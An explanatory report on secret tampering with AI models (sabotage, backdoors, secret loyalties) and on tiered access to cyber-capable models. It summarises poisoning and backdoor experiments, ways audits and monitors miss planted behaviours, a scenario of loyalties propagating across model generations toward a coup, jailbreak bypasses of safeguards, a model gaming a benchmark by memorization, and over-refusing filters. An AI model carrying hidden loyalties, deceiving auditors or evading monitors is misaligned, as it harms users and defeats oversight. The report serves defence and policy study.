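A developer can keep its weights and methods from every rival and still run a model that somebody has secretly changed. Such a model has lost its integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Under this definition, a secret change counts even if it is authorized, as when a chief executive who has the authority to change a model hides the change from the people who rely on it.

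### Sabotage, hidden triggers and secret loyalties

Sabotage makes a system worse at its job. A saboteur might make Larkfield's model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne think developers can detect sabotage of a model fairly easily, because a damaged model scores worse on routine tests. A slow decline would be harder to notice.

A model with a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, behaves normally except when it receives a certain input, such as a phrase or a type of document. Larkfield's model might write safe software for everyone except government contractors, whose code would contain subtle flaws. Larkfield's tests would miss this behaviour unless they happened to include the trigger.

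A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal, without its users or auditors knowing. It doesn't need a fixed trigger to act on that loyalty. If Larkfield's model advised a government ministry, it might recommend the principal's companies for a contract one week and play down a report critical of the principal the next.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, places such behaviours on two scales: how wide a range of situations triggers them, and how freely the model chooses what to do. A fixed response to a fixed trigger is at the bottom of both. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models are capable enough to reach the top, but think models may be soon. The same poisoning technique that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one a hidden plan.

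It can be hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether anyone planted a loyalty on purpose. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a publicly available model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the developer, xAI, called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty by Forethought's definition, which requires that somebody intentionally caused it.

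### Why tampering can be worse than theft

If a thief copies Larkfield's weights, Larkfield may lose its lead, but the hospitals and ministries that use its model can rely on it as much as before because the original still works. With tampering, these users themselves install a model that has been altered to act against their interests.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers poison a leading coding model so that it adds small flaws to American software. The developer finds out nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the compromised code, so government and industry have to rebuild years of work. The scenario illustrates a real weakness, because if a handful of models write most software, one successful attack reaches everyone who uses the affected model.

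It is less clear whether sabotage would do more harm than theft. If a saboteur slowed Larkfield's research by 10% for two years, Larkfield would lose about 2.4 months of progress, while a theft could cost it a lead of six months or more. Sabotage would do more harm if Larkfield had no lead to lose, or if the sabotaged model ran a power grid and failed during a war.

The danger grows when a model helps to build its successors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one record in a million. Human oversight is stronger than this figure suggests, because software selects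 suspicious records for staff to read. But if that software has the same hidden flaw as the systems it monitors, staff may never see the records that matter.

Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about harmful goals that arise by accident in training, which each generation of models could pass on to a more capable one. A goal planted deliberately could spread the same way. Someone who corrupted the model that trains Larkfield's next models might gain influence over all of them, rather than the single model a thief would get. People at AI companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, so for now a corrupted model would have to get past them too.

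### How a loyalty could pass from one model to the next

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how this might happen. They think an executive at a leading AI project is the most likely person to plant a secret loyalty, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also do it. At the time, they thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model undetected, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. They expected both obstacles to weaken as AI improved and took over AI research.

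Suppose AI systems have replaced most of Larkfield's engineers. Larkfield trained these systems to follow any legal instruction, after managers rejected stricter ethical limits as bad for productivity. The chief executive tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and no human engineer is there to refuse the order or report it. Each generation then builds the next with the same loyalty, and eventually Larkfield sells a model to the army. The army tests the model carefully, but the loyal systems have had several generations to prepare for those tests. If the army then puts the model in charge of weapons, the chief executive may be able to use it to seize power.

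This account holds only if the people hiding a loyalty stay ahead of the people looking for it. Forethought concedes that detection will improve as AI improves. But auditors may have much weaker AI than Larkfield does, or too little access to its models and training data to use the best methods.

The loyalty also has to survive each new generation. If each one had a 10% chance of losing or exposing it, the loyalty would have a 59% chance of lasting undetected through five generations (0.9⁵). An executive whose AI researchers could test for the loyalty and restore it would have better odds. The odds would be worse if some of Larkfield's researchers were still human and asked questions.

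Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because they have the motive, the resources and a record of sabotaging important technology. They rate insiders as only moderately likely, partly because the legal penalties are severe. The disagreement with Forethought may be partly about timing. A state has to break into Larkfield or recruit someone there, and it can try that today. An executive gains most once AI has replaced the colleagues who would notice the tampering.

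Both accounts nevertheless single out executives as especially dangerous. Junior engineers may work more closely with the training data, but they don't appoint the people who check their work. According to Banerjee and Aarne, senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of what can happen when leaders have power without accountability.

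### What the experiments have found

Planting a simple hidden trigger takes very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make each model produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

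For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

These models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is much simpler than acting on a hidden loyalty. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a trigger.

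In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden behaviours set off by triggers, and safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviours. According to Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), training the models on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour could hide it instead of removing it. The *Sleeper Agents* models are several generations old, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen now. The kind of later training also seems to matter. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), training on examples of good work weakened a planted behaviour, while training by reward generally preserved it.

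In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested how well auditors can find hidden behaviours. One team trained a model with a hidden objective, and other teams with different amounts of access tried to discover it. Lamerton and Roger report that methods for examining a model's internal workings could recover the objective, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country, and had been further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts, or 58.0% when the investigator had the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts and collected the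 answers.

Real auditors might do worse, because they wouldn't know in advance that there was something to find. The test also doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator might succeed more often.

Lamerton and Roger tested a narrow secret loyalty in May 2026. They trained three sizes of an open-weight model to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit one politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to set it off and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that weren't.

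Auditors who questioned the models in five standard ways found nothing until they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no method succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model. Each result is based on only 30 answers, so a method that failed every time could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, however, suggests that questioning from outside could probably catch a secret loyalty today. That may be true of a broad loyalty, which would affect many conversations, but Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence against it for narrow ones.

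Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples of the data by how worrying they looked. It identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger in their largest models with a share nearly 20,000 times smaller. The comparison is rough because the experiments involved different stages of training and different behaviours, but a monitor that can detect poisoning at 3% may well miss a few hundred documents among billions of words.

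Access to a model's internal workings may help reveal tampering. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces that simple tools can detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases resembling the trigger for a model's hidden behaviour without setting off that behaviour. But an attacker who mixed the planted behaviour into broader training might leave fainter traces. Pistillo and colleagues also report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish deployed models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

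### Defences and their gaps

One basic defence is a record that nobody can secretly edit. Larkfield would log where its training data came from, which model generated any artificial data, every change to the data or code, and who approved it. The log would help investigators trace a planted behaviour to its source and identify later models that might have inherited it, though it wouldn't prevent tampering. Forethought suggests that defenders may be able to succeed only if they record all the training data, so developers may need to build the recording systems well in advance.

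Filters can remove some poisoned data before training. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack and a filter catches 99.9% of those planted, the attacker has to plant about 250,000. This makes the attack harder, but perhaps not too hard for a state. Banerjee and Aarne also cite research in which poisoned data got past an AI judge that had exact details of how the attack worked.

With two-person approval, nobody can change the data, the code or the released model alone. If one employee in a hundred were willing to tamper secretly, about one in ten thousand randomly chosen pairs would consist of two such people. The protection is much weaker if the tamperer can choose the second person, or if that person approves changes without understanding them. Two copies of the same AI model shouldn't count as two approvers, because they would probably share any hidden flaw.

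Reproducible training lets an inspector repeat part of a training run and check that the result matches. Suppose Larkfield divides a run into 1,000 stages and an inspector repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, using about 2% of the original compute. The inspector would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching someone who interfered with 100 stages, but only a 2% chance if they interfered with one.

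But repeating a stage with the same poisoned data produces the same poisoned model, so the check can show that Larkfield followed its recorded recipe, but not that the recipe was free of tampering. The check is also difficult because repeating a training run doesn't normally give identical results, and saving everything needed to repeat each stage would take an enormous amount of storage.

Larkfield can also sign its finished weights cryptographically, so a data centre can confirm it is running the approved model and not one an attacker has swapped in. This is much harder during training because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

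Independent auditors can look for what these measures miss, preferably with access to the weights and training data as well as the model's answers. Because auditors may miss it too, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend monitoring and restricting models in use, in case someone has compromised them. Customers could buy models from several developers and use them to check one another.

Some defences against tampering can concentrate power. For example, Larkfield could divide its data filters among several teams so that a dishonest employee couldn't learn how to get past all of them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this, but acknowledge that it gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

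### A chief executive behind excellent defences

Suppose Larkfield has reached SL5, and foreign spies have failed for years to get into its shielded buildings. Its chief executive now wants the company's next model to favour him.

Without entering the building, he tells the AI systems that do most of the research to add some confidential training material. Two managers have to approve the change, so he picks two whom he promoted, and they sign after reading a short summary. The limit on outgoing data doesn't stop him because he isn't taking anything out. After training, Larkfield signs the weights, and every customer can confirm that its copy is genuine. Outside auditors question the model for a month but never ask about anything that would trigger the loyalty.

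The defences have kept out every spy, but some of those defences have also helped the chief executive. Strict separation between teams stops engineers from comparing what they know, and secrecy rules make it risky to complain to outsiders. Removing the defences would let spies in, so Larkfield needs additional controls that its chief executive can't override.

The company could send a copy of the training log to an outside body as the work happens, so that the chief executive couldn't alter it later. One of the two approvers could answer to a regulator, so that he couldn't choose or dismiss that person. Auditors could inspect the training data and report to someone other than him. Forethought also recommends training AI research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties. That works only if he hasn't already tampered with those systems, so the other controls have to be in place first.

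Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. Larkfield's chief executive could try to abolish the outside approver, for example, but the regulator would notice.

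## Graded access: who may use which version

The developer of a finished model has to decide who may use it and for what. Graded access means giving people different versions of the model, or different permissions, depending on who they are and what they need.

Graded access builds on structured access, the term Shevlane (2022) used in *Structured Access* for letting people interact with an AI system at arm's length instead of giving them copies of it. The developer then has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from removing those restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought both were easier if the developer ran the system as a cloud service than if users ran it on their own hardware.

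### From the developer's own staff to everyone

Access can be anything from internal use only to open weights. Each step outwards costs the developer some control.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can see | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | All use, if it keeps logs | Any person or task | All access |
| A few chosen partners | Partners' requests and the answers | Any applicant or request | A partner's access |
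| Vetted applicants, with looser safeguards | Requests, answers and verified identities | Any applicant, and requests outside the approved work | One user's access, or just the looser safeguards |
| The public, through an online service | Requests and answers, but often not who is really asking | Requests that a filter catches, and known abusers | Accounts, or the whole service |
| Customers with a locked copy on their own computers | Only what the software reports back | New copies and updates | Little, once a customer breaks the lock |
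| Anyone, with open weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of their requests, so the developer sees less than the table suggests. Withdrawing access stops only future use. A bank or a criminal that has used a model to find a hundred software flaws still knows about them after losing access.

A developer can start with a few partners and widen access later, but it can't take back published weights. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limited access to their strongest models at first.

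### From application to answer

A bank might employ someone to attack its payment software before criminals do. The public version of a model will probably refuse to help this employee write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains how the employee could get a version that will help.

The bank applies for access rather than the employee. It proves its identity with its legal name, address and registration number. (Someone applying alone shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie.) The bank then describes the work, supplies evidence such as testers' professional certificates, and confirms that someone with authority over the software approves each test in advance. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use.

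Anthropic offers three levels of access, all of which include its Mythos models:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
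| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

In the second tier, smaller AI systems called classifiers still check what the employee asks and what the model answers, but they let through the kinds of work her tier covers. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data are forbidden in every tier. Anthropic stores requests and answers for Mythos models for 30 days by default, and staff can review what the automated checks flag. The bank needs separate approval to use its access on a customer's systems.

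OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced security tests. The looser safeguards apply only when an approved user turns them on for a particular request, so most of that user's work still goes through the ordinary filters.

Ordinary filters block a lot of harmless work, mostly because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A developer can make the filter more lenient for everyone and miss more harmful requests, or it can find out who its users are and relax the filter for some of them.

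### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but said it would not release the model to the public. The company judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first users were 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. About 150 more joined in June, from over 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet security requirements.

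This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and the programme's roughly 200 members were at most 0.1% of that number.

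### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, the company had written that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for a general release at this level, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either.

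Three days after the launch, the US government put both models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

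Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass had exposed very little. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, the suspension denied attackers almost nothing, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

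Access to the less restricted version then widened quickly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, in August the company let business customers run Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product and began working with security companies to build it into their tools. Customers could get the model's findings but could not direct it freely. The three-tier programme opened on 6 October, and existing Glasswing members moved to its top tier. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for a successor, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, at about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

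In April only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. Six months later, an individual researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply for access to one. The models had improved in the meantime, so Anthropic was trusting far more people with more capable models and relying on identity checks and classifiers to offset the added risk.

### GPT-6 Astra

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that most customers would get Astra with those abilities behind filters, while a small group of testers got access to the most advanced abilities. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout annoyed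 customers who had to wait even for the ordinary version, and that chief executive Sam Altman apologised.

OpenAI assesses applicants to Daybreak on their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. By late November, organisations approved for Daybreak Red could use Astra with looser safeguards, as could their employees with only Blue permissions. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, every user needed Red permissions. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, required a further approval. The tightest restrictions apply to the newest models, and older models become easier to access over time.

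### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September. Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon* reports that only some partners in Google's Fairwind Program got it at first. Fairwind had opened four weeks earlier with more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology got access first.

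Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets conditions for access to Google's specialised cyber model. Google checks each organisation's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use the model, and may not share or resell access.

Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers around the world, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Access had first depended on whether Google trusted an organisation, and now depended on whether a customer paid. Two weeks is a short head start for defenders, since large organisations often take longer than that to install a fix.

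### How well do the barriers hold?

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so it tries to make the serious ones rare and hard to develop. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

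When Anthropic restored Fable 5, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, but this was weak evidence because the model had been open to the public for only three days. Anthropic also reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The figure of over 99% covers one known technique for which Anthropic had just trained the classifier, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against unreported techniques.

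Before launching Astra, OpenAI tested it against attempts to jailbreak it into prohibited cyber work. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded would be about 51% (1 − 0.915⁸). Real attempts aren't independent, and they leave records that can get an account closed. One forbidden answer is also far from enough for a working attack. Still, the calculation shows why a developer can't rely on refusals alone and has to watch for users who keep trying.

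A refusal rate also counts all failures equally, whether the model explained something found in any textbook or helped attack a bank. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would distinguish such cases. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can learn of it. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. Governments had no agreed scale of this kind in June.

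The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's launch settings "a little too trigger-happy". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that security workers were running into high refusal rates at several companies. Outside sensitive fields, the safeguards can have little effect on performance. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%.

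Filters do not stop an intruder who uses an approved person's account. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April used a digital key, and widening access creates more keys to steal. Anthropic has tightened its rules accordingly. Members of the Defense tier had to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use such keys at all. But applicants attest to their own security controls, so a careless organisation may gain access by overstating them.

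### A hospital in a poor country

For example, a public hospital with two security staff, little money and a history of ransomware attacks can use ordinary public models to review code and install known patches. If it wants to analyze the ransomware that has just locked its records, a filter may block the request, and the hospital will need to apply for access to a less restricted version.

The hospital's work makes it a strong candidate for the Defense tier, which Anthropic describes as suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure and which doesn't require the certificates that the Red Team tier does. Its location may be a bigger problem. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including the legal environment it works in, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities to other uses, and the risk that someone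 forces the organisation to give access. These risks are real, since a government could order the hospital to hand over its account, but the hospital can't remove them by securing its computers better.

Money is another obstacle. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI invites critical infrastructure organisations and nonprofits to ask for subsidised access but guarantees neither funding nor access. Google funds 35 clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities, all in the United States.

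The hospital could still benefit without being admitted. If a Glasswing partner makes its records software, the hospital will receive better software, provided it has someone to install the updates. An approved security firm could also run the model for the hospital and deliver finished repairs. Neither arrangement helps much during an attack, when two overworked people need answers that night.

### A university critic of the developer

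An academic who has published evidence that a developer's safeguards fail might want to use its less restricted model in her next study. None of Anthropic's published criteria excludes critics. She could apply for the Defense tier as an individual, but the Red Team tier, which would allow more revealing experiments, is only for organisations. Her university could apply, and would have to show that someone with authority over the systems had approved each test. If she wanted to attack the developer's own system, the developer would have to approve.

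Her research might also look like abuse, because she has to try to make a safeguard fail to find out whether it does. Anthropic may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. By default, it would also have a record of her experiments before she published them. Researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a company programme, which helps get flaws fixed but is less useful to someone who concludes that the company shouldn't have released the model.

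A developer might be fair to a researcher who studies it, but neither she nor her readers could tell, because a refusal for security reasons would look the same from outside as a refusal over an embarrassing paper. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide whether such researchers get access.

### An allied government

Governments can get access more easily than the hospital or the critic. Google puts them among the first to receive it, OpenAI has a separate application for them, and Anthropic accepts government teams that test their own systems. However, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An allied country's health ministry might therefore qualify more easily than its intelligence agency, even if that agency runs the country's cyber defences.

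The ally's larger problem is that another government can overrule the developer. Anthropic reviews every application to its Specialized tier with the US government. The US government's order in June covered all foreign nationals and made no exception for friendly states. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the order frustrated customers in the security and technology industries. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and US organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. An ally that had built the defence of its power grid around Mythos 5 would have lost it the same day, without any say in the decision or a date for getting it back.

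This gives allies a good reason to keep open-weight models as a reserve, even weaker ones, because nobody can switch them off from abroad.

### Who decides, and who hears an appeal?

The developers write the criteria and judge the applications, with the US government taking part in the most sensitive ones. The developers have their own reasons to be too generous or too strict. OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), which gives it a reason to let large customers in, though under its rules a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. Developers also have a reason to be too strict, because wrongly admitting an attacker may make the news, while wrongly refusing a hospital probably won't.

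None of the three companies' published rules describes an appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. OpenAI directs approved users whose defensive work is blocked to its support staff. Google DeepMind promises to respond to partners who meet its criteria, but it is unclear what response other applicants will get.

Reapplying helps an applicant who forgot a document, but not one the company refused because of its country or customers, since those will be the same in a week. Such an applicant needs to know the reason and to have someone else review the decision.

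Developers can fairly object that an impostor could use detailed reasons for refusal to write a better application. To prevent this, an outside reviewer could read the whole file in private and tell the applicant only the general ground for refusal. Developers could also publish how many applicants they admit and refuse, by country and type of organisation, without helping any particular impostor. These figures would show whether hospitals in poor countries are getting access.

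Urgent cases would need a faster route than any of these. A hospital under attack can't wait seven days to reapply.

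## Does restricting access make the public safer?

Keeping a model from most people costs money, time and openness, and the cost makes sense only if the public ends up safer. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The model would greatly help attackers.
2. Restricting it would stop attackers from having anything as good for a useful length of time.
3. Defenders would use that time to make attacks rarer or less harmful.
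4. The harm prevented would outweigh the benefits and outside scrutiny that the public gave up.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true, so moderate confidence in each isn't enough to accept it. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41% (0.8⁴).

Most of the evidence is about hacking, which researchers can test safely in simulated networks. This evidence may not apply to biological weapons, where tests are harder to interpret and defences work differently.

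### How much a restricted model adds

Whether restricting access makes the public safer depends on how much a model adds to the tools attackers already have. Software updates are a good test. When a company publishes a security fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out what was wrong, and attack people who haven't installed the fix. This used to take experts weeks. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used.

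In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 recent security fixes for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel. Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had restricted access, wrote working exploits for eight of the Firefox flaws in about 12 hours. It also wrote eight for Windows that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Opus 4.8, a public model tested with its safeguards off, wrote two for Firefox and none for Windows. The restricted model was therefore much better at writing exploits than the public one, and an attacker using the public one would also have had to get past its safeguards.

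Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its restricted models are very capable, but outside evidence also suggests that they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

Xiao and colleagues point out, though, that an attacker who has written an exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Firefox test also used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser's defences.

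Test scores can also overstate a model's skill. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original.

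Attackers now move fast in practice too. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, within ten hours. It is unclear how much AI contributed to either attack.

### How long restriction lasts

Restricting access to a model stops making the public safer once attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere, most likely by downloading it. Researchers estimate how long this takes by finding a closed model that performs as well as a new open-weight model and comparing their release dates.

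*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the gap in hacking ability using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One of the networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI publishes an index of general ability and a separate one for hacking, and summarises both in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. The Decoder reports a further estimate by Lyptus Research, based on 291 hacking tasks.

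| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models as a group | Hacking | 5.7 months |
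| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates are close, considering how much the tests differ, but they are less consistent about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's average gap in general ability had been about three months in October 2025.

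A sudden advance could lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the trend, they should match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its April 2026 release, between March and June 2027. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

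On one skill they came close much sooner. Anthropic had GLM-5.3, released in August, attack flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. So the restriction delayed wider access to a similar level of this skill by about five months.

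GLM-5.3 did worse at whole attacks. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Open-weight models may therefore match the best closed models at writing exploits before they match them at using exploits inside a large network.

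The lag also limits what better protection of the weights can achieve. If the trend holds, a rival will probably publish a model as good as Larkfield's within about six months. At a 10% risk of theft a year, the chance that someone steals Larkfield's model in that time is about 5%. Larkfield could spend billions to keep its weights safe for a decade and still deny criminals the model's abilities for only half a year. Protection is worth more against a state that could otherwise steal each new model as it appeared, because that state would never fall behind.

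### Safeguards on published weights

A developer that publishes its weights can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who downloads the weights gets a model with the refusal training but can leave out the screening and monitoring, which run alongside the model.

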